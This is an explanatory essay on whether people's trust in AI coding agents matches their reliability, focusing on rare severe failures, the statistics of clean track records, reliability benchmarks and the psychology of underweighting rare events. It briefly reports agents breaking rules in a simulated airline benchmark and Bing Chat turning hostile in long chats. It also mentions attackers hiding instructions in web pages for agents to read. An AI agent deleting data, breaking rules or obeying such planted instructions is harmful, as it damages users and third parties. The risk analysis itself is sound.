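# Trust calibrated to average AI reliability and the risk of rare severe failures

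## What does it mean for trust in AI to be calibrated?

Trust in an AI system is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the work in question. People who use coding agents have to judge that reliability daily. A programmer installs one and at first reads every command before letting it run. The agent fixes a bug and writes some tests, and the commands turn out fine. After a few weeks, the programmer reads only the commands that look odd. After some months in which nothing has gone wrong, the programmer switches on auto-approval, a setting that lets the agent act without asking, and leaves it to run through lunch. The programmer may have learned how reliable the agent is, or may just have stopped checking, and it is hard even for the programmer to tell which.

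This programmer is invented, but *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), describes much the same drift. Willison has 25 years of experience and no longer reads every line that coding agents write, even for production software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, consistently gets routine code right, such as code that runs a database query and returns the result. Willison still feels guilty about not looking, and worries about one day trusting the agent "at the wrong moment". Anthropic's own figures suggest the drift is common. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users use full auto-approval in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience use it in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt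 the agent more often, so they still do some checking in a different way.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools rather than only answering. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studies OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, where it can run commands, change files, look things up online and send email. Delegation means letting an AI system complete a task or take an action instead of doing it oneself. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) distinguishes it from consultation. A traveller who asks an AI for ideas and then plans the trip is consulting it, while one who accepts the AI's itinerary unchanged has delegated the planning. Oversight means checking an AI system's work and being able to stop or correct it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes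 a default form of oversight in which a person had to click "approve" before the agent ran a command or changed a file.

### Trust, reliance and the diagonal

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour. People tend to rely on what they trust, but circumstances also affect whether they do. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves, while a programmer facing a deadline may let an agent run without trusting it much. Usage records therefore show reliance, and trust has to be inferred from them with some care.

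Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Overtrust leads to what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse, which is overreliance that can end in people failing to monitor the machine. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause of it. They also describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit, so on this account more caution is not automatically better.

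A person's trust can match AI's capability on average even if they distinguish poorly between agents, tasks or conditions. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. Someone who trusts a mediocre agent almost as much as an excellent one has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A programmer whose trust has high functional specificity will let the agent write unit tests unsupervised but not migrate a database. If their trust also has high temporal specificity, it will drop when conditions change, such as when the agent moves from a test server to the live one.

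Two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on how much people's trust in AI depends on the task. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and fixed its accuracy separately for each task. Participants carried some of their trust from one task to the next. Someone who ended one task rating the AI 10 points more accurate began the next one rating it 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but about half as fast as under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Pochampally and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. Their 20 computer science students, who used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, trusted it more on some tasks than on others. Sending an email to a professor drew the lowest trust (3.10 out of 5) and the strongest wish for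 the agent to ask first (4.65). Checking which file to submit for a grade carried higher stakes, but the students could verify the answer, and it caused no such reaction.

The two results are compatible, though, because the first is about beliefs in the AI's accuracy and the second is mostly about what people permit it to do. A person can carry a vaguely good opinion of an AI from one task to the next and still want to see an email before the AI sends it. The students were also new to agents of this kind and spent only 25 to 30 minutes working with one. Their study is reasonable evidence that people can tell irreversible actions from harmless ones on the first day, but it doesn't show whether they keep doing so after six months.

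### Right on average, wrong on the task at hand

Average reliability is the share of tasks a system gets right, with every task and error counted equally. Local reliability is how likely the system is to be right on the user's particular task. The two can differ because AI systems are better at some tasks than others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call these abilities "jagged" in the *International AI Safety Report*, meaning that a system may excel at hard problems and fail at easier ones.

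Suppose 95% of a programmer's requests to an AI agent are routine, and the agent gets 99.9% of those right. The other 5% are database migrations, which it gets right 82% of the time, so its overall success rate is about 99%. A programmer who applies that average to migrations expects one in a hundred to fail, when nearly one in five will. The programmer's trust is accurate by the usual test because it matches the average, but it is far too high for migrations, where mistakes do serious harm.

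Specificity would fix that in principle, because a programmer who tracked migrations separately from other tasks would see the failures. The other gap is worse because it remains even when the user knows the right error rate for every kind of task.

### Two systems, both 99% accurate

Suppose two AI agents each get 99 tasks in 100 right, and each correct task saves the user $10. Agent A's errors are all trivial and cost $20 each to fix. Agent B makes the same trivial errors, except that in one task in 10,000 it deletes a database, which costs the user $500,000. The deletion is a severe failure, meaning an error whose cost is very large compared with the gain from one delegated task, often because nobody can undo it.

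| Expected over 10,000 tasks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tasks | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Trivial errors | 100 | 99 |
| Ruinous errors | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Net value to the user, unchecked | $97,000 | −$402,980 |

The two systems occupy the same point on a graph of trust against accuracy, and a user who trusts each of them "99%" is perfectly calibrated to both. But they call for opposite treatment. If checking costs $1 a task, checking system A wastes money, because it takes $10,000 to avoid at most $2,000 of small errors. For system B, a check that always caught the ruinous error would turn a large loss into a gain of about $87,000. If the check caught fewer than about 83% of the ruinous errors, however, delegating to system B would still lose money.

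Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object to accuracy scores on this ground. Nobody can tell from such a score whether an agent's failures are badly formatted answers or deleted files. They propose a separate safety score:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

Severity counts as 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. If we treat the two invented systems' trivial errors as low-level violations and the lost database as a high one, system A scores 0.9975 and system B 0.9974. The scores barely differ, even though the formula accounts for severity, because the scale makes the lost database only four times as bad as a trivial error, while in the example it is 25,000 times as bad. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because the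 average would obscure an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. They also treat any worsening in safety as a hard constraint. The example suggests going further and counting the worst outcomes separately.

Some other fields already assess severe failures separately from average performance. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is separate from any measure of how well flights go in general. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) note that many candidates with high overall marks in one school's medical exams had missed actions essential to patient safety. In some licensing examinations, certain critical errors fail a candidate regardless of their other marks.

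### The argument in four claims

The worry about growing delegation is that users treat system B as if it were system A. This worry rests on four claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

1. A clean record is weak evidence about rare failures. Someone who has delegated 1,000 tasks to system B has about a 90% chance of never having met the ruinous error, and so of holding a record with nothing in it to mark the system off from A.
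2. People give rare failures too little weight and, as the successes pile up, stop looking for them. Psychologists call the slackening of attention automation complacency. The essayist Johann Rehberger, whom Willison (2025) quotes, thinks organisations do it too: they drop human oversight because "it worked last time", and take the absence of a successful attack for proof of security.
3. Each user ignores costs to others. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not make the decision an externality. If an unchecked agent leaks a customer file, the customers bear much of the harm, while the programmer keeps the whole of the afternoon saved.
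4. Shared models make failures coincide. Many users run the same few models, so a single flaw can surface in thousands of places at once. Failures that tend to happen together because the systems share a model, data or cause are correlated failures, and they are harder to absorb than the same number of accidents spread over a year.

A clean record does not by itself lead users into a mistake, since a user who understood the statistics would stay careful. The psychological claim is needed to explain how thin evidence leads to misplaced confidence. Externalities can reduce checking even when users make no mistake. A user with perfect knowledge of system B could still rationally skip the check if an employer or customers would pay for the lost database. Correlation matters most for whoever has to deal with the total losses, such as an insurer or a government, and may be invisible to every individual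 user. Somebody can therefore reject the psychological claim entirely and still think there is too little checking.

### The case that people are getting it right

Another reading of the programmer with the auto-approval switch is that the agents got better and trust rose with them, as Lee and See's diagonal requires. On this view, a rise in directive use, where the user gives the AI a whole task and takes the result with little back and forth, is what good calibration looks like when the tools improve. Willison compares this to managing engineers. When another team hands over a service for resizing images, nobody reads all its code. They use it, and look inside if something breaks. Willison is not quite comfortable with the comparison, because Claude Code, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose.

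Its defenders can add that a person who reads every harmless command has less attention for anything else. Delegating too little also sacrifices benefits. In the example, refusing system A forgoes $97,000. The Decoder reports that Anthropic speaks of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they get in practice. If so, disuse may be the more common error.

People can also approve fewer actions without reducing oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic made this mode the default after tests in which the check matched or outperformed people reading prompts. Users can also make the worst outcome less severe without knowing how likely it is. If system B has a good backup, so that the deleted database costs $5,000 to restore instead of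 $500,000, it earns about $92,000 over 10,000 tasks with nobody checking its work. A programmer who turns on auto-approval inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent cannot reach anything valuable, may therefore have thought carefully about rare failures.

Even the advocates of automatic approval want an exception for system B's kind of error. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The two sides disagree about whether a person who hasn't read commands for months will notice when one of those changes comes up.

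## Why does a good track record say little about rare severe failures?

A programmer who turns on auto-approval after a few months without problems is treating those months as evidence that the AI is reliable. They are good evidence about common errors, but weak evidence about an error that occurs once in thousands of tasks.

### The delegation rule

Suppose that delegating a task saves the user an amount b, after subtracting the cost of small errors that are easy to fix. With probability p the agent causes a severe failure, which costs L. On average each delegated task is then worth

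b − pL

Delegating is worthwhile when b is greater than pL, or equivalently when p is below b/L. If a task saves $20 and a severe failure costs $100,000, the break-even rate is 20/100,000, or 1 in 5,000. The agent is worth using unchecked only if it fails severely less often than that.

This version of the rule assumes that the user would never cause a severe failure when doing the work by hand, but programmers delete databases too. A user whose own rate of severe failure is h should compare b with (p − h)L. A programmer who would wreck something once in 3,000 tasks could use an agent with a rate of up to about 1 in 1,900 and still benefit on average. The rule also treats losing $100,000 as exactly 5,000 times as bad as losing $20. A freelancer who would go bankrupt from losing $100,000 should insist on a lower rate. L should include any costs to other people, which users may be tempted to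 leave out.

### A losing agent with mostly happy users

Now suppose the agent's true rate is 1 in 2,000, and that the user would have made no such error alone. Each task saves $20 and does $50 of damage on average, so delegation loses $30 a task. Over 500 tasks the average user loses $15,000. But the chance of getting through all 500 without a severe failure is

(1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

Out of 1,000 such users, about 780 have saved $10,000 each and had no severe failures. The other 220 have had roughly 250 severe failures, costing $25 million in total. Anyone who pooled all 1,000 records would see the problem at once, but each of the 780 users sees only their own.

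A spotless record does shift the odds a little. Suppose a much better agent has a severe failure rate of 1 in 20,000, well below the break-even rate. It would have a clean record over 500 tasks about 97.5% of the time, so a clean record is only 1.25 times as likely with this agent as with the bad one. A user who initially thought they were equally likely to have either agent should now be about 56% confident that they have the good one. This lowers the expected damage per task from $27.50 to $25, which is still too high to justify delegating.

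### The rule of three

Statisticians have a shortcut for working out which failure rates a clean record can rule out. They ask how high the rate could be before a clean run of n tasks became a surprise, and usually call something a surprise if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. That means solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n when there are no failures in n trials.

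For 500 clean tasks the bound is 0.6%, or 1 in 167, which is 30 times the break-even rate. An agent that failed that often would do $600 of damage per task on average. To bring the bound down to the break-even rate of 1 in 5,000, the user needs 15,000 clean tasks. In general, the user needs about 3L/b clean tasks, where L is the cost of a failure and b is the saving per task. In the table, the saving stays at $20 per task and the user delegates 20 tasks every working day.

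| Cost of one failure | Break-even rate | Clean tasks needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1 in 10 | 30 | A day and a half |
| $2,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 weeks |
| $100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 3 years |
| $1 million | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 30 years |

People are right to trust their own experience with most tools, because a few days or weeks of use will show whether a tool is reliable enough when its errors cost a few hundred dollars. That much experience is not enough when an error could cost $100,000, even though the daily work may feel the same.

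The bound is an upper limit, so 500 clean tasks don't suggest that the agent actually fails once in 167. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 is twice as safe as it needs to be, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 tasks without a severe failure. If it fails once, the user needs about 23,700 tasks in total to reach the same level of confidence. Users who demanded this proof before delegating would therefore reject many agents that deserve trust. Gathering the proof is also dangerous, because a user who ran the 1-in-2,000 agent unchecked for 15,000 tasks should expect seven or eight severe failures.

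### What a Bayesian would expect

A defender of the programmer could object that nobody should decide by upper bounds. People should act on their best estimate, and Bayes' rule supplies one. It needs a prior, meaning what the user believed about the failure rate before the first task. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n tasks with no failure, a user with this prior expects a failure rate of

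1/(n + 2)

After 500 clean tasks, the estimated chance of a severe failure is 1 in 502, so the expected damage is about $199 a task, or about ten times the saving. This user should start delegating after 4,998 clean tasks, about ten times the record in the example. The rule of three requires three times as many because it uses a cautious limit instead of an average.

A uniform prior is too pessimistic for a commercial coding agent, since it implies an even chance that the first task will end in disaster. The user can instead start with a prior that favours low rates but updates in the same way (a beta distribution whose first parameter is 1). If this user breaks even after 500 clean tasks, with an estimated rate of 1 in 5,000, their estimate before the first task must have been 1 in 4,500, so nearly all of their confidence came from the prior.

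The record matters more under other priors. Someone who thinks agents are either almost perfect or plainly dangerous will learn a lot from 500 clean tasks, because a plainly dangerous agent would have failed by then. But the belief that there are only these two kinds of agent must also come from somewhere other than the record.

So a programmer who delegates to an agent after 500 clean tasks may well be rational, but mostly because of what they believed about its risks beforehand. Those beliefs can be well founded. The developer may have tested the agent thoroughly, or the user may have confined it to a sandbox, which protects the database as well on the first day as after a year. Months without a problem are a weak reason to switch on auto-approval compared with knowing that the agent only works on a copy.

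### When the past is a poor sample

This reasoning assumes that tasks are independent and that the failure rate stays constant. Real work departs from these assumptions in several ways, most of which make a clean record less informative.

The developer may change the model. If a user collected 500 clean tasks over ten months and the developer updated the model a month ago, only about 50 of those tasks involved the present model. By themselves, those 50 put an upper bound of roughly 6% on the failure rate. The other 450 are still evidence if new versions tend to be at least as safe as old ones, but the user has to justify that belief about the developer separately. An update can also make an agent safer, in which case its old failures are out of date too. The agent's surroundings also change. Rabanser and colleagues point out that organisations migrate their databases and that outside services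 alter the format of their responses. They want evaluators to repeat the same tests at intervals, because an agent's reliability can decline without anyone noticing.

Errors can also build on each other within one session. Rabanser and colleagues recall the early weeks of Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, when the chatbot's replies became hostile or declared love for the user during long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. A hundred short, pleasant conversations would have given a user little warning of how the chatbot could behave in long ones.

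A good track record may also depend on the user's own checks. If the programmer read every command during the first 300 tasks and stopped a few bad ones, those 300 clean tasks are a record of the agent and the programmer working together. Rabanser and colleagues call the human reviewer a backstop and credit it with letting coding assistants spread widely despite their imperfect reliability. Once the programmer stops reading the commands, the agent is working without the checks that helped produce that record. A programmer who kept count of the commands they stopped would have much better evidence than one who remembers only that nothing went wrong.

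Past failure rates are the poorest guide when someone causes failures deliberately, because an attacker can choose both the moment and the target. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page for an agent to read. Rabanser and colleagues study only natural variation and accidental faults, not deliberate attacks.

Finally, the tasks differ from one another. If one task in 20 is a database migration, 500 clean tasks include about 25 migrations. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 12% on the failure rate for migrations, compared with 0.6% for all tasks together.

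### Gans's model of uneven reliability

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies users who know an AI system's average reliability but not its local reliability. It compares the system to a bridge whose pylons are things the AI knows and whose planks are its guesses about everything else. The planks sag more when the pylons are farther apart.

Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages them gets (2 + 8)/2 = 5 metres. But a person walking across spends only 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

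0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If the walker's safety limit is an average of 6 metres, they should stay off a bridge that looks safe by the engineer's figure. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox, and it arises because long gaps take up more room than short ones, so a randomly chosen point is more likely to fall in a long gap.

In the formal model, tasks lie along a line. The AI knows the right answer at randomly placed points and interpolates between them. Gans assumes that the true answer follows a Brownian motion, a very jagged random path, so that a small change in the task can change the answer a lot. For a task x between two known points x₁ and x₂, the expected squared error is

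(x − x₁)(x₂ − x) / (x₂ − x₁)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over the gap between two neighboring known points is one sixth of the gap's length. With λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the average gap around a user's task is 2/λ. Users therefore face an average error of 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) they would expect from the average gap.

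The user gains 1 from a perfect answer and loses the squared error divided by q, where q is the user's tolerance for error. High stakes, or answers that are hard to verify, make q small. A user who can't see local reliability must use the AI for everything or not at all, and should use it if q is at least 1/(3λ). As in the delegation rule, this user is comparing a gain with an average loss. A user who could see local reliability would decide task by task, using the AI wherever the expected error was below q. When q is exactly 1/(3λ), the first user only breaks even, but by Gans's formula the second gets about a third of the value of a flawless tool.

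Uneven reliability can therefore make people too cautious as well as too trusting. The walker who refuses to cross gives up the firm 2-metre spans along with the sagging ones. In Gans's account, users who fear rare catastrophic failures may avoid a tool that would work well on many of their tasks, because they cannot tell which tasks those are. Better models only partly solve this problem. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and lowers the average underfoot to 3.4 metres, so the walker can now cross, but 80% of the distance is still on the long spans.

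The doubling of experienced error assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, which may not be true. Many people bring popular tasks, for which developers have plenty of training data. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), also by Gans, gives the general condition: a system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when it is worst at the tasks an organisation uses it for most. A programmer who delegates mostly routine code may see fewer errors than a benchmark would suggest, but that makes a clean record even less informative about the occasional migration.

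The model also doesn't treat severe failures separately. Losses rise smoothly with the squared error, so the model can represent a deleted database only as an enormous error or a tiny q. It is more useful for explaining why success on one task may not carry over to a task that looks similar. For decisions that depend on rare, severe failures, Gans recommends that evaluators publish measures such as the worst result for any group of tasks alongside the average. The other paper recommends that providers report performance by category, so that organisations can reweight the results for their own mix of work.

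### Measuring reliability beyond averages

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure some of what an average leaves out. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on four aspects of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web and handle files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions and made the agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time.

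The consistency score for a task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts or fails in all five scores 1, while one that succeeds in three scores only 0.04. Constant failure counts as consistent because a user can plan around a task that always fails. Consistency was low for all the models. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. Most of the agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the same request was reworded.

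The results on predictability are the most relevant to Gans's problem. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its own confidence, then checked the ratings for calibration and discrimination. An agent has good calibration if it gets about 80% of tasks right when it reports 80% confidence. It has good discrimination if it reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% every time, and is right 70% of the time, has perfect calibration but no discrimination. A user who wants to decide task by task whether to trust the agent needs discrimination most, because without it the ratings show only the agent's average accuracy. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones.

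The newest models in that study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, some of them newer than these, on questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam's 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants.

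Humanity's First Exam scores models on consistency, which is much harder to achieve than occasional success. The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* calculates that a model that gets a task right 80% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 41% chance of succeeding every time. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 86% under this rule.

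That drop is smaller than random errors would produce. According to Faisal, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%. Its errors must therefore cluster, with the model failing repeatedly on a few families and hardly ever on the rest. This is fairly good news for users, because they have a chance of learning where a fixed weak spot lies. Among the 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception, so a user might reasonably trust answers about text and check those about pictures.

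The clustering also matters for long jobs. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks because the errors add up. If errors are random and each step is 97% accurate, the chance of a flawless run falls below half at 23 steps. That chance depends much more on which steps the job contains when errors are clustered.

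Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam therefore leans towards known weaknesses, so 86% isn't the reliability that people should expect on everyday questions. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' single-attempt scores.

Neither study directly measures the rate of severe failures. The exam contains single questions that models answer without tools, and miscounting mugs does no harm. Rabanser and colleagues come closer, because the agents in τ-bench issue refunds and change bookings, and a language model judged whether they broke the rules. Recent models broke the rules less often, and high-severity violations were rare. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites the detailed results, in which GPT-5.5 committed medium- or high-severity violations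 on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%. These rates are high, but a typical violation was a wrong charge or refund in a simulation, which is much less severe than a $100,000 loss.

The tests are also too small to detect very rare failures. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 runs. If none of them had ended in a severe failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.3% on the severe failure rate, more than 100 times the break-even rate in the $20 example. With no severe failures in the 825 GAIA runs, the bound would be 0.36%, still 18 times the break-even rate. Even these bounds are too low, because five attempts at the same task are not five independent trials.

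Aviation has the same difficulty on a larger scale. To confirm the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours from a clean record alone, airlines would need three billion hours without a catastrophe, equivalent to one aircraft flying nonstop for about 340,000 years. Safety engineers therefore list the ways a system can fail and estimate how likely each one is. Rabanser and colleagues mention that the US nuclear regulator models thousands of potential failure modes in reactors. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, but a user can at least list the files, accounts and systems that an agent has permission to change.

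## Do people underweight rare failures when they learn from experience?

A clean record is weak evidence about rare failures, but people have to act on it anyway. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have studied how people weigh rare events when they make choices, mostly using small lotteries on a computer screen. They found that people tend to overweight a rare event when told the odds, meaning they choose as if it were more likely than it is. But people tend to underweight the same event when they learn about it only by trying the lottery. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

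*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compares how parents and doctors see the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents who look it up read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Doctors know this figure too, but most have seen many vaccinations and never a seizure afterwards, so they may worry less than the parents. Similarly, people who use AI agents every day may worry less about an agent deleting a database than people who read about such cases.

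### Reading the odds and sampling them

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known account of how people treat risks that are described to them. The average result of a gamble is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added together. In prospect theory, people multiply by a decision weight instead, and for small probabilities the weight is larger than the probability. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* cites a choice between losing 5 for certain and taking a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Both options cost 5 on average, but only 20% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants took the gamble. If people overweighted rare failures by AI agents in the same way, they would check the agents' work too much.

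Participants in Barron and Erev (2003) chose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons, without a description of the payoffs, and saw what each choice paid. In one problem, the first button always paid $3, while the second paid $4 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. Hertwig and colleagues report that 63% of choices went to the second button, whereas only 20% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants preferred that gamble when they read about it. The rare event here is getting nothing, and the people who had learned by pressing buttons seemed to mind it much less.

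Barron and Erev's participants had also chosen many times instead of once, which might have explained the result. Hertwig and colleagues therefore separated the two factors. They gave each of 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel, three problems from a set of six. Half the students read the odds. The other half pressed the two buttons as often as they liked, with nothing at stake, and then made a single choice for real money at 2 cents a point.

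| Better option on average | Alternative | Chose the better option after reading the odds | Chose the better option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
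| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction that underweighting predicts. Only the difference in the second row could plausibly be due to chance. Ignoring a rare disappointment sometimes led the students who sampled to choose the better option, as in the first row.

The choice in the third row is the closest to delegation. Accepting the certain loss of 3 points is like spending effort to check an agent's work, and taking the gamble is like skipping the check. Most students who read the odds chose the certain loss, while most of those who sampled took the gamble.

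### Missing the rare event or discounting it

A student who took that gamble may never have seen the loss of 32, or may have seen it and given it too little weight. The difference matters in practice for AI because failure statistics would help a user who has never seen a severe failure, but may do little for a user who has seen one and keeps relying on the AI anyway.

Many of the students had missed the rare event. They made a median of 15 draws per problem, about seven from each button. With seven draws, there is nearly an even chance of never seeing a 10% event. Similarly, a user who gives an AI a few hundred tasks will usually not see a failure that happens once in 2,000. Across the six problems, 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the loss of 32, 12 of the 25 students who sampled saw the loss less often than expected, and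 all 12 took the gamble. Only six of the other 13 did.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that this explains nearly everything. Suppose 100 people face the problem in the last row and try each button eight times. About 82 of them will see only zeros from the button that offers a 2.5% chance of 32. For about 73, the choice will seem to be between nothing and a possible 3. Taking the possible 3 is a sensible response to what they saw, so their choice can be explained without any special psychology of rare events.

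Fox and Hadar obtained the original data and replaced the true odds with the frequencies each student had actually seen. Most choices then agreed with prospect theory, at about the same rate as choices from description. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben-Gurion University and asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates followed the observed frequencies closely, with a median correlation of 0.97. Prospect theory fitted 63% of choices when applied to these estimates, compared with 40% when applied to the true odds. This is good evidence that events missing from the students' samples drove the original result, but 63% is not far above the 50% expected by chance, so much of the behaviour remains unexplained.

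Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied with experiments in which nobody could miss the rare event. In one, 121 students in Boston chose between lotteries that each of them had earlier rated as about equally good. Some read the odds. The others emptied two virtual boxes of 100 balls each, one ball at a time, and could keep a tally on paper, so they knew the exact contents before they chose. Even so, only 38% of them picked the lottery with the rare large prize, compared with 56% of those who read the odds. Barron and Ursino acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. All the students had made their earlier ratings from descriptions, so the lotteries may not have felt equally good to those who emptied the boxes.

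Their other experiment is more like working with an agent. For 100 rounds, 24 Technion students chose between losing 3 points and taking a 15% chance of losing 20. After each round they saw what both options had produced, and everyone saw the same sequence, with exactly 15 large losses. They took the gamble 74% of the time overall. In the second half they took it 80% of the time, even though they overestimated the chance of the large loss. When Barron and Ursino asked them during that half how likely it was in the next round, the average answer was 27%, although the students had seen it in only about 16% of rounds.

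Both options lost 3 points on average, so the experiment shows that these students leaned toward the gamble, but not that choosing it made them worse off on average. It also suggests that surveys could miss underweighting. A programmer may tell a researcher that the agent is bound to break something eventually and still approve its next command without reading it.

Barron and Ursino also reanalyzed Barron and Erev's data, in which people made 400 choices in a row. They kept only the participants who had seen the rare event about as often as expected, which left roughly half. In four of six problems, the choices barely changed. In the other two, people chose the better option more often, but most still preferred the worse one.

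*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap averaged 10 to 13 percentage points, depending on the measure, far below the 36 points in the original study. When people chose between a risky option and a certain one, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare event became rarer. When both options were risky, one of the two measures showed almost no gap. Small samples were the largest cause, as Fox and Hadar had argued. When people decided for themselves how long to sample, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes in 36% of cases. But a gap remained in experiments that had practically eliminated sampling error.

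Researchers still disagree about what explains the rest of the gap. Klingebiel and Zhu argue that people respond to how confident they can be, based on a sample, that one option is better. A sample supports less certainty than a stated probability does, so on this account part of the gap comes from having a sample instead of a stated probability, whether or not people gathered the sample themselves.

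When a failure happens once in thousands of tasks, the main reason users underweight it must be that so few of them have ever seen it. But people can also underweight a rare loss when they know the odds, which matters if somebody tries to correct users by telling them the risk. Erev describes an experiment in which participants chose between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, with the odds displayed throughout. They took the gamble 49% of the time before receiving any feedback, and 65% of the time after five rounds of seeing results. Erev says people in this position behave as if they believe "it won't happen to me". A warning label on an AI agent may therefore work best before users have much experience with the agent.

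One objection is that all these losses were tiny. In the problem with the loss of 32, choosing wrongly cost less than half a cent on average, and few people would press a button 50 times to save that. Someone with a production database at stake might sample more and think harder. Wulff and colleagues found that the gap was about the same whether or not researchers paid participants according to their choices, which counts a little against this objection. But those payments were small too, and laboratory experiments don't expose students to losses as large as $100,000.

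### The wave after a loss

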